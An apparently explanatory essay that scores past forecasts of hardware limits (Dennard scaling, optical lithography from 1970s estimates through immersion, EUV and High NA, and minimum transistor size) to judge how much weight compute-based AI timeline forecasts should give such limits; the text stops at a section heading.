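# The track record of hardware-limit forecasts and what it means for compute-based AI timelines

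## What a hardware-limit forecast claims and how to check one

A hardware-limit forecast is a claim that some measured property of computer hardware will stop improving at a stated value, by a stated date, or both. Engineers have published such forecasts since the early 1970s, covering chip-printing resolution, transistor size, clock speed, wiring, memory and power. Some were right, and some were wrong by large factors. This record matters for artificial intelligence because many AI forecasts extrapolate past growth, usually in computing power. When a hardware expert says a physical limit is near, the forecaster has to decide how far to believe it.

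In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a professor who studies how to run AI models efficiently, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wrote that GPUs, the highly parallel chips on which most AI runs, "will no longer improve meaningfully", that their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that perhaps one or two years of scaling remained. A week later Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presented a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu argued that developers badly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together would bring another factor of ten. The two positions are compatible, because a chip's peak speed could stall for years while programmers learn to get more out of the chip.

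### Chips, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns a current between two other terminals on or off. A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds millions or billions of transistors and the wires between them. Manufacturers use light to print the pattern, a technique called lithography, so the finest line they can print largely determines how many transistors fit. Half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines, is a reliable measure of that fineness. A process node is a generation of manufacturing, such as "45 nanometres" (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The name once matched the size of a real feature on the chip but no longer does, so anyone scoring a forecast stated in node names must first convert them to physical lengths.

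The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known training run.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval, which has been about two years since the mid-1970s. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, drew the first version in 1965 from a handful of data points that showed a doubling every year. He extended the line ten years, to about 64,000 components in 1975. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) compared that line with the chips that companies later sold and found a good fit, though he had not expected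 much precision. The trend describes what the industry managed to make at a price customers would pay, and nothing in physics guarantees it.

Dennard scaling is closer to physics. It is the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together makes it faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divided every dimension and every voltage by the same factor κ, and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The electric field inside the device then stays the same and the current falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The area falls by κ² as well, which gives

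(V/κ × I/κ) ÷ (A/κ²) = VI/A

and the heat from each square millimetre does not change, however many more transistors sit on it. Switching delay falls by κ. The team built devices with κ = 5, and the measured curves matched those of the larger transistor after rescaling.

They also reported an exception. A transistor that is nominally off still leaks a little current, and how steeply that leakage falls as the gate voltage drops depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. If the voltages are lowered far enough, the leakage becomes intolerable. Designers can instead keep shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage, but James Meindl reported in *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, a survey of chip limits from the early 1980s, that power density then rises with the cube of the scaling factor. Halving the dimensions at the same voltage therefore makes each square millimetre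 give off eight times the heat.

### From the chip to the AI forecast

Several steps separate a chip's speed from a forecast about AI. Chip performance is the FLOP/s of one device. Price-performance is the computing rate, or the total number of operations, that a dollar buys. It can improve more slowly than chip performance because faster chips may cost more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that GPU improvements have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, unlike those of ordinary processors in the best years of Moore's law. Training compute is price-performance multiplied by the money spent. Effective compute, the quantity that AI forecasters most often tie to what models can do, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

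Estimates of growth in price-performance range only from about 1.3 times a year in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) to 1.4 times in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Training compute has grown far faster, at about 5 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November 2026. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* calculates the growth in spending by dividing 5 by 1.4, which gives nearly 3.6 times a year. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from larger budgets. For algorithms, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a gain of 3 times a year, which brings growth in effective compute to 15 times a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher figure for algorithms, around 6 times a year.

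We can use these rates to estimate roughly how much a ceiling would slow the growth of effective compute. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a thousandfold if algorithms improve threefold every year.

| Spending on training | Price-performance grows 1.4 times a year | Price-performance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.6 times a year | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Stays flat | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |

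A complete halt in price-performance delays the thousandfold gain by about four months while budgets are growing very rapidly, and by a year and a half once they level off. The calculation probably understates the delay, because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in that investment slows algorithms too. A ceiling on electricity or chip supply, unlike a halt in price-performance, would cap training compute whatever the budget. Timeline models such as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combine these inputs into a probability for each date, so a forecaster needs to know which input a ceiling affects.

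### Which limits design can change

Experts who say that chips are approaching "the limits of physics" can mean very different things. Meindl sorted the limits into five levels, and engineers still use the scheme. The examples below come partly from the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a later version of the scheme that includes numbers.

| Level | Source of the limit | Example | What design can change |
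|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Laws of nature | Least energy for one switching event, 0.05 to 0.1 electronvolts at room temperature | Nothing |
| Material | Properties of a substance | How fast silicon conducts heat away | Only the choice of material, and seldom |
| Device | Shape and make-up of a transistor | Shortest gate that can still turn the current off | The transistor's structure |
| Circuit | Transistors and wires working together | Switching energy of a logic gate, about 40,000 electronvolts in 100-nanometre technology | Voltages, wiring, layout |
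| System | Architecture, packaging, cooling, chip size | Heat that a package can remove | Nearly everything |

The circuit figure is roughly half a million times the fundamental one, so a designer can run into problems at the circuit level long before reaching the limit set by thermodynamics. Each level is also subject to the constraints of the levels above it in the table, which is why the National Academies appendix describes system limits as the most restrictive, as well as the most numerous and nebulous.

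Device limits depend on the device's design as well as on physics, so they can change. The same appendix put the shortest workable channel, the path that the current crosses beneath the gate, at about 100 nanometres for a plain transistor, 50 for one with a different distribution of impurities, and 25 for one with two gates, which nobody then knew how to manufacture. All three designs obey the same laws of physics, so a forecaster who quoted only the 100-nanometre figure would have been reporting the limit of one design.

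Even a fundamental limit constrains less than it seems to. No signal can travel faster than light, and the appendix described this as the most binding of the fundamental limits, because pulses on the best long wires already travelled at about half that speed. But designers can still shorten the distance a signal has to travel, and the appendix called for chip architectures that do so. Limits that real machines operate nowhere near are little help in forecasting the next decade, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) argues that several fundamental limits are loose in this way.

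Cost can limit progress before any of these other limits is reached. In 1995, Moore recalled that a piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. He had come to think that money would determine how fast the technology progressed. Meindl's scheme can also account for cost, since at every level it separates theoretical limits from practical ones that depend on manufacturing.

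### Scoring a forecast

Checking a hardware-limit forecast requires five things: the quantity the forecaster capped, the value of the cap, the date, the assumptions, and what then happened to both that quantity and the wider trend it contributed to. *Moore's Law, AI, and the Pace of Progress* repeats a popular quip that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The quip is poor evidence because it counts the predictions without checking them.

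Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that the peak 32-bit performance of a single GPU will level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, sometime between 2027 and 2035. The forecast is unusually easy to check because it specifies a quantity, a range of values and a range of dates. Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (units that each process their own stream of work) explained almost all the progress. It then assumed that transistors will stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors, which together limit both sources of progress. The forecast leaves out stacking circuits in three dimensions and uses the process node as a stand-in for transistor size.

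The forecast is not yet due, and it could come true without much effect on AI forecasts, because the capped quantity excludes tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Dettmers's forecast is harder to check. It concerns performance per cost, but it sets aside tensor cores, faster memory and lower-precision arithmetic as one-off gains and gives no number for what would count as a meaningful improvement. If price-performance rises in 2027, people could disagree over whether the rise refutes the claim or is another one-off gain.

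Dates and values need separate treatment, because forecasters often derive one from the other. Meindl reported an estimate that optical lithography would reach its limit at feature sizes of 0.75 to 0.50 microns (a micron is 1,000 nanometres). Features measured 2.0 microns in 1982 and halved every six years, so the limit would arrive between 1990 and 1994. An error in either the value or the rate moves the date, so the date can be wrong even if the value is right.

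The industry passed the limit in that estimate, which is the simplest outcome for such a forecast. By 1995 the industry was already building factories for 0.25-micron chips, and Moore's doubts about conventional optics applied to 0.18 microns and below.

In other cases the limit holds, but a workaround (a change of material, design or architecture) keeps the wider trend going. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it packed too much power into too small an area. Manufacturers turned to chips with several cores. Clock speeds have risen little since, but total operations per chip kept climbing. In Epoch AI's data, more cores and smaller transistors account for nearly all of that gain.

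An extrapolator should worry about a limit that holds and slows the wider trend. This happened to Moore's law early on. Meindl split the growth in components per chip into three factors. Up to 1972 or 1973, finer features contributed 8.7 times per decade, larger chips 5.7 times, and tighter packing of the layout about 21 times, for a total of roughly a thousandfold. Then designers ran out of empty space to remove, as Moore argued in his 1975 forecast. The packing factor dropped to 2.1 per decade and no other factor made up the difference, so the total fell to about a hundredfold. Growth continued, but extending the old trend by ten years would have overestimated the number of components per chip by a factor of about ten.

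A forecast's score can depend on which wider trend it is judged against. The stall in clock speed was a real slowdown for programs that run on a single core, but it mattered much less for AI training, which spreads its work over thousands of cores. For AI timelines, the relevant trend is the number of operations a developer can buy and use, and the scorer should choose that trend before looking at the result.

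### Roadmap targets

Many of the numbers in this history come from roadmaps of shared targets that the semiconductor industry published as the NTRS from 1994, the ITRS from 1999 and later the IRDS. Unlike a forecast, a roadmap target gives the value that the industry must reach by a certain year to stay on trend, often with no known way of getting there. Markov describes the ITRS as a record of obstacles and possible solutions, built on consensus estimates that its editors revised frequently. Companies that make chips, tools and materials can plan around the same dates, which helps the industry meet the targets. Meeting a target is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and revisions weaken that evidence further unless the scorer uses the original edition.

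A miss is more informative because it happened despite a whole industry's efforts to avoid it. According to Markov, early consensus estimates had processors running at 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre node, but the actual chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Roadmaps can also contain actual hardware-limit forecasts. The 2022 IRDS, quoted by Epoch AI, forecast that the shrinking of a chip's basic dimensions would slow and saturate around 2028. This should be scored as a forecast because the industry has no reason to want it to come true.

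## Optical lithography: the limit that kept moving

Engineers have confidently forecast the end of optical lithography since 1977, but chipmakers kept using it to make their finest patterns for about four more decades. The forecasters used a short formula, so we can check which of their inputs were wrong and by how much.

### How light prints a pattern

A chipmaker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens projects the image onto the resist. Developing chemicals strip away the exposed resist, and the rest shields the surface beneath it during the next step, such as etching. The factory repeats the cycle for every layer, aligning each with the ones below to within nanometres. *FAB Expectations*, a 2008 overview published by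 the optics society SPIE, gives 30 or more masks for a chip of that time and a speed of more than 100 wafers an hour.

The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest detail that such a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A smaller value means finer lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. It equals the sine of half the cone's angle multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. Air has an index of 1, so a lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask and the angle at which light strikes the mask.

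For a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25 if resolution means half-pitch. Fine parallel lines on a mask split the light into several beams, and the lens must catch at least two of them or no lines appear on the wafer. Finer lines spread the beams further apart. When two beams just fit through opposite edges of the lens, the half-pitch is 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture.

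A second formula gives the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Here k2 is another process constant, set to 0.5 in the calculations below. Halving the wavelength halves both the resolution and the depth of focus. Doubling the aperture also halves the resolution, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so a sharper lens doesn't help if the depth of focus is too small.

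### The forecast of 1.44 microns

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, drew on more than a hundred interviews with people in the lithography business to reconstruct what experts believed in the late 1970s. They put k1 at about 1 and the largest practical aperture at about 0.167. The machines of the day used light of 436 nanometres, which gives a resolution of about 2.6 microns. The experts doubted that anyone could go much below 240 nanometres with optical light, and so the limit was

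1 × 240 nm ÷ 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nm, or 1.44 microns.

Henderson calls the 240-nanometre source the "i-line", but lithographers normally use that name for 365-nanometre light, as van Schoot, Lok and colleagues do in their list of wavelengths in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*. The figure of 1.44 microns is based on the 240-nanometre wavelength. With 365 nanometres, the same calculation would give 2.2 microns.

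The experts had two reasons for stopping at 0.167. The leading machines scanned the image across the wafer with curved mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to build such mirrors with a larger aperture. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. Setting one formula equal to three times the other gives

k2 × wavelength ÷ NA² = 3 × k1 × wavelength ÷ NA, and therefore NA = k2 ÷ (3 × k1) = 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.167.

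The wavelength cancels out, so a bigger lens looked useless at any wavelength. Shorter wavelengths seemed to be the only way to print smaller features, and the experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to replace optical ones before the end of the 1980s.

### How the assumptions failed

The predicted limit on lens size was the first to prove wrong. In 1978 manufacturers introduced machines that used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would adopt them widely. The forecasters had assumed that optics had little room left to improve. Then Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the business and made advances in lens design that Western rivals took some years to match. Apertures reached about 0.43 during the 1980s.

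Those lenses would have been of little use if chipmakers had kept insisting on the 3:1 ratio. As the machines neared their supposed limit, chipmakers worked harder at managing focus, and by the early 1990s the best factories could work with a ratio of about 1:1. Replacing 3 with 1 in the equation above raises the largest usable aperture from 0.167 to 0.5. The depth of focus at 240 nanometres falls from 4.3 microns to about half a micron.

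Finally, better resists and tighter control of production lowered k1 from 1.0 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. The table applies these changes one at a time, always with 240-nanometre light.

| Change | k1 | Aperture | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1970s forecast | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger glass lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 microns |
| Largest lens at a 1:1 focus ratio | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 microns |
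| Better resists and control, in factories | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 microns |
| The same, in research settings | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 microns |

The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of six, even at the wavelength it assumed. Henderson argues that people in the industry mistook current performance for a physical limit because they had worked with the same components for so long. The formula was correct, but experts put the wrong values into it. Those values depended on lens makers, resist chemists and the chipmakers themselves.

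Henderson picked this case because the forecasts had failed, so we can learn from it how such forecasts go wrong, but not much about how often they do. She points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have neatly explained the end of optical lithography as something the Rayleigh formula had predicted.

By 1994 the experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns, which the industry would reach in three or four years at its pace then. They had updated the inputs but kept the method, since 0.2 microns is roughly the limit implied by the best laboratory value of k1 and the largest lens then expected. The theoretical floor for k1 was half that laboratory value.

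### Costly bets on a successor

Companies acted on these forecasts. Some invested in X-ray and electron-beam lithography before 1970, and at least one was using electron beams in limited production by 1977. IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography.

X-rays have a wavelength of about 1 nanometre, short enough to satisfy the Rayleigh formula, but X-ray lithography was difficult in almost every other way. In a conference talk reported by SemiWiki, William Siegle looked back on his career in lithography and called X-rays the field's big blind alley. The method needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, as its source. Its masks were thin membranes that carried the pattern at full size, whereas an optical machine can shrink the image of a larger mask, typically five times the final size according to Henderson, which tolerates larger errors. Above all, Siegle said,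 the X-ray programme rested on the false assumption that optical lithography could not get past 0.25 microns.

Optical machines also kept improving, so rival methods had to print finer features to replace them. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which would have beaten the optical machines of the late 1970s. By 1994, Henderson estimated, an X-ray machine needed to reach about 0.1 microns to displace optical machines, and nobody could make robust masks that fine. A narrow electron beam can write fine lines but takes a long time to cover a wafer, so electron-beam lithography became less competitive as features shrank. It remained in use for making masks.

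According to *Limits of Lithography* (2001), optical lithography's rivals failed largely for economic reasons, because improving the existing method a little was always cheaper than replacing it.

The next major forecast came from the industry's own roadmap. Levinson (2002), chairman of the roadmap's US lithography group, summarised the 2001 edition in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*. He wrote that the industry would need a successor such as extreme ultraviolet or electron projection lithography from the 45 nm node on, unless there came "some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". Levinson knew the field's record. SPIE traces a joke among lithographers, that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away, to a 1997 handbook chapter he co-wrote.

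This forecast was much better than the one from the 1970s. In 2001 the roadmap's node names still referred to the half-pitch of memory chips, so the 45 nm node meant lines of about 45 nanometres. The shortest wavelength then entering production was 193 nanometres, and the highest numerical aperture that manufacturers later achieved in air was 0.93. With k1 at its floor of 0.25, these values give a minimum half-pitch of 52 nanometres. A single exposure with 193-nanometre light in air therefore could not print the 45 nm node, however much resists improved.

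### Immersion and multiple patterning

The roadmap included one more optical step, to light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres. Levinson noted that the machines would have to limit oxygen and water to a few parts per million, and that suppliers would need to develop new mask materials and resists. The industry dropped the plan and put water between the lens and the wafer instead.

Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at 193 nanometres, so filling the gap with it raises the maximum aperture from 1 to 1.44. This has the same effect as shortening the wavelength to 134 nanometres, which is less than the 157-nanometre light would have offered in air. The technique, called immersion lithography, let chipmakers keep their 193-nanometre lasers. SPIE reported in 2008 that immersion machines could resolve 37 nanometres. Even at the minimum k1, that requires an aperture of at least 1.30, which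 is impossible in air. The standard immersion lens has an aperture of 1.35.

| Light source | Wavelength | Aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm in air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 157 nm in air (abandoned) | 157 nm | 0.93 | 42 nm |
| 193 nm in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, high aperture | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

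The limit of about 36 nanometres for a single exposure with 193-nanometre light has held, but chipmakers got round it by exposing the same layer more than once. In double patterning, they split a dense pattern between two masks, each with lines far enough apart for the machine to print, and the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. Three or four masks allow even denser patterns. This is a workaround in the previous section's sense, because the formula limits what each exposure can print but not how many exposures a layer can have.

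The workaround adds patterning steps. A chip at the 7 nm node can take up to 34 with 193-nanometre light, compared with nine with extreme ultraviolet, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Each extra step takes time and can introduce a defect. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, still made 7 nm chips for Huawei this way, though its yields may be too low for high volumes.

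The name "7 nm" exaggerates how far optical lithography has come. On the long-range roadmap of the Belgian research centre imec, metal lines at that node repeat about every 40 nm, a half-pitch of about 20 nm. That is still about 70 times finer than the limit forecast in the late 1970s and ten times finer than the one experts gave in 1994. Compared with the 2001 roadmap, it is only a little over two times finer.

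### Extreme ultraviolet light, many years late

Extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used before it. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask is a mirror too. The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so the source has to be very powerful. In current machines, a laser vaporises droplets of tin, and the hot tin gives off the light.

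The roadmap that was too pessimistic about optical lithography was also too optimistic about its successor, EUV. In 2016, Donis Flagello, who worked for the lithography company Nikon, recalled that the industry had once forecast EUV in volume production for the 45 nm node. Chipmakers reached that node in about 2007 without it. Nine years later, Flagello's *Forecasting Optical Lithography* still described EUV's economics as questionable.

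Nikon sold 193-nanometre machines and had no EUV product, so Flagello had a commercial reason to be sceptical, but EUV really was delayed, largely by its light source. In 2008 SPIE asked whether anyone could generate enough EUV light to process 100 wafers an hour, the rate needed to make the method economical. At the time of Siegle's talk, optical lithography was at the 14 nm node and developers still needed to raise EUV source power to between 100 and 250 watts. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of EUV machines, reported in *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (February 2022) that EUV was in high-volume production at the 5 nm node.

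A forecaster who relied on the 2001 roadmap would have underestimated how long optical lithography would last and expected EUV more than a decade too early, two errors that partly cancelled out. Chips kept shrinking until EUV arrived because immersion and multiple patterning extended optical lithography.

### High-aperture machines in 2026

The first EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and at the floor for k1 they can print a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres. They are already close to that limit. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that imec's roadmap relies on them until about the 2 nm node, where metal lines repeat roughly every 21 nanometres, a half-pitch of about 10.5. For finer patterns, chipmakers can either go back to exposing each layer several times or buy ASML's newer "High NA" machines, which have an aperture of 0.55.

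Intel began using High NA in volume production in July 2026, for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. By September it had run more than a million wafers through the machines, including wafers for tests and research, according to *Intel Foundry and ASML Collaborate to Accelerate Industry Readiness*, the companies' announcement on Design & Reuse. *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, gives later targets for other chipmakers: 2028 for the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and 2030 for TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer.

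Depth of focus is again the main technical objection. With k2 at 0.5, raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 cuts the depth from about 62 nanometres to 22. Chen argues in *High-NA Hard Sell* that 22 nanometres is probably too little for a resist of reasonable thickness. Chipmakers overcame a similar objection in the 1980s, and Intel says its High NA layers perform at least as well as those from the older machines. But Intel qualified the same layers on both types of machine, so these chips do not yet test the finest patterns that High NA is meant to print.

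The new optics also halve the area that the machine can expose at once, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. This matters for AI because data-centre chips often use nearly all of the larger area. To print such a chip with High NA, a manufacturer must expose it in two halves and stitch them together. ASML and its customers plan to remove the restriction by using masks twice as long, with a pilot line by 2031 and volume production by 2033. ASML expects the larger masks to raise the machines' productivity by 40%.

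### What is planned next

ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes its optics, have published a design for a further step, Hyper NA, with an aperture of at least 0.75. The Rayleigh formula gives a floor of 4.5 nanometres, and the companies expect to print lines of 5 nanometres, as 快科技's *ASML官宣最强光刻机接班人！Hyper NA EUV光刻机蓝图公布* (2026) reported in October. Today's light sources would still work, and Zeiss can already make accurate enough mirrors. ASML has begun development but has not committed to production, and it expects the machine in about ten years. An earlier paper, *Mask-side Hyper-NA EUV imaging on the SHARP microscope*, suggested that Hyper NA could arrive soon after 2030, so the expected date has already slipped by around five years.

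Several companies are working on other light sources. The American start-up xLight is developing a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast electrons. In June 2026 it was raising $350 million, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) describes a plan to supply light as a shared utility rather than build a source into every machine. Another start-up, Substrate, has returned to X-rays.

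In China, Langdao Silex has shown an EUV source that it says is 90% domestic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts. Developers once considered 100 watts the minimum for production, and ASML has revealed a 1,000-watt source. After the experience with X-rays, a forecaster should give little weight to promised dates for any of these sources until one of them runs in a factory at a competitive speed.

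### Whether cost has become the limit

A High NA machine costs about $380 million, two to three times as much as an older EUV machine. Leong (2026), in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*, puts the price at more than $350 million. Henderson put the price of a lithography machine at a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million dollars in the early 1990s.

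Those prices are less alarming given how much more the machines can print. Since the late 1960s, the price of a machine has risen roughly a hundred-thousandfold. But lines have shrunk from 10 microns or more to about 10 nanometres, so about a million times as many features fit into the same area, and the machines have also become much faster. The cost of printing one feature has therefore fallen greatly. *Limits of Lithography* attributes roughly half of the historical improvement in cost per function on a chip to lithography, which suggests that about half of the trend would be at risk if the cost of printing a feature stopped falling.

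For High NA the comparison is closer, and cost has delayed the adoption of a machine that already works. Cutress cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which one High NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as one on an older EUV machine. A layer therefore costs 25% more if one High NA exposure replaces two older ones, but about 17% less if it replaces three. SemiAnalysis expected the new machines to become the cheaper choice for most layers only around 2030, the year TSMC has chosen for adopting them.

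A delay of this kind matters less for expensive chips. Suppose that a High NA machine lasts five years, runs 80% of the time and processes 175 wafers an hour, the speed that Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports for the current model. It would expose about six million wafers, at a purchase cost of about $60 each. A wafer holds around 60 of the largest data-centre chips, so each exposure adds about a dollar per chip, excluding stitching, masks, materials and running costs. Even 20 such layers would add only about $20 to a chip that sells for thousands. The cost will probably affect the makers of cheap chips first, because their margins are much thinner.

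Buyers in 2026 do not appear to have reached the most they will pay. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes demand that is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030. AI chipmakers are currently limited more by the number of machines than by the price. ASML's output depends on how fast Zeiss can make optics, and *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that the first new building at Zeiss's main site opened four years after work on the expansion began.

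## The smallest possible transistor

Even if a factory could print any pattern, a transistor below a certain size might no longer switch off. *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1971) gave an early estimate of that size, based on the physics of the device rather than on what factories could then do. The industry still passed the paper's limits by a wide margin.

### An estimate from 1971

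The gate controls the current that flows through the channel from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain. A thin layer of silicon dioxide, the gate oxide, insulates the gate from the channel. In a short channel, the drain also starts to influence the current. Its voltage clears mobile charge out of the silicon around it, and if the cleared region reaches the source, current flows regardless of the gate's voltage, an effect called punch-through.

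Adding more impurities to the silicon, a step called doping, can hold the cleared region back. But heavily doped silicon takes a stronger field to turn on, which requires a thinner oxide. If the oxide is too thin, it breaks down under the field or lets electrons tunnel through. Tunnelling is a quantum effect in which particles cross a barrier they lack the energy to climb. The thinnest workable oxide therefore limits how heavily the silicon can be doped, which limits how short the channel can be.

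Hoeneisen and Mead calculated a minimum channel length of 0.24 microns for a transistor running at 2 volts, with about 0.15 microns as the extreme. This was roughly a tenth of the length of the smallest transistors of the day. Sugano (1975), in *Physical and Technological Limits in Size of Semiconductor Devices*, repeated the argument with round numbers. The oxide had to be at least 50 ångströms (5 nanometres) thick, so the channel had to be at least 0.2 microns long.

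Hoeneisen and Mead found chance variation in the number of impurity atoms less restrictive than the oxide, while Sugano considered it the most serious limit. Sugano calculated that about one in 500 regions meant to contain 1,000 impurity atoms would be off by more than 10%, which would leave a large chip with many faulty transistors.

Hoeneisen and Mead calculated from the size of the transistor that dynamic circuits, which hold information as a temporary charge, could have at most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre. At the growth rate of the time, the industry would reach that density within a decade. They noted that they had considered only planar devices, which lie flat in the surface of the silicon, with silicon dioxide as the insulator.

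TSMC began volume production of N2, its 2 nm process, in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. The research firm TechInsights estimates that N2's densest logic cells hold 313 million transistors per square millimetre, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports. That is 3.1 × 10¹⁰ per square centimetre, about 310 times the upper end of the 1971 ceiling and 3,100 times the lower end. Each transistor in those cells takes up about 0.003 square microns, equal to a square less than 60 nanometres on a side, compared with 1 to 10 square microns at the 1971 ceiling.

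The forecast's date was wrong in the other direction, because it was too early. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) described processors with tens of millions of transistors, so thirty years after the forecast, rather than ten, processors were only around the lower end of the range.

The caveat does not explain the failure, because planar silicon transistors broke the size limits before the industry gave up planar transistors and plain silicon dioxide. Taur, who worked at IBM, estimated that a 100-nanometre channel needed an oxide about 3 nanometres thick, and both figures are well below the supposed minimum.

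The oxide limit moved because tunnelling has no sharp threshold. The current rises exponentially as the oxide thins, so the minimum thickness depends on how much leakage the chip's user will accept. Taur assumed a total gate area of 0.1 square centimetres and a tolerable leakage of 10 amperes per square centimetre, or about one ampere for the whole chip. With those assumptions, the oxide could be as thin as 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres. Memory that stores information as charge tolerates less leakage and needs a thicker oxide, which may partly explain why the 1971 minimum was higher.

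The punch-through limit depended on where engineers put the dopants. Sugano had already pointed out in 1975 that a lightly doped drain avoids punch-through. Taur later calculated that a carefully shaped region of extra doping around the source and drain would cut the minimum channel length by nearly half.

### Limits expected since the 1970s

Hoeneisen and Mead were optimistic for their decade. In a lecture, Hiroshi Iwai, a transistor researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, listed the limits that engineers had expected (岩井, 2016, *半導体微細化ロードマップの終焉とその後の世界*, "The end of the semiconductor scaling roadmap and the world after it").

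| When engineers expected the limit | Size | Expected cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 micron | Limits of optical lithography |
| 1980s | 0.25 microns | Tunnelling through the gate insulator |
| 1990s | 0.1 microns | Various |

In about 2000, forecasters added a limit of 10 nanometres. Iwai remarked that the end had always been two or three generations away, and compared the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, from the French laboratory CEA-Leti, has a similar list of limits and is similarly harsh about the forecasts.

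Simple extrapolation was more accurate than the forecast of a 0.1-micron limit. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations (1988)* noted that the smallest features on commercial chips had shrunk by about 13% a year since 1958, and extrapolated that trend to 0.5 microns in the early 1990s and 0.1 microns around 2000. By 2002 Taur was discussing what would happen below the 100-nanometre (0.1-micron) generation.

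### The red brick wall

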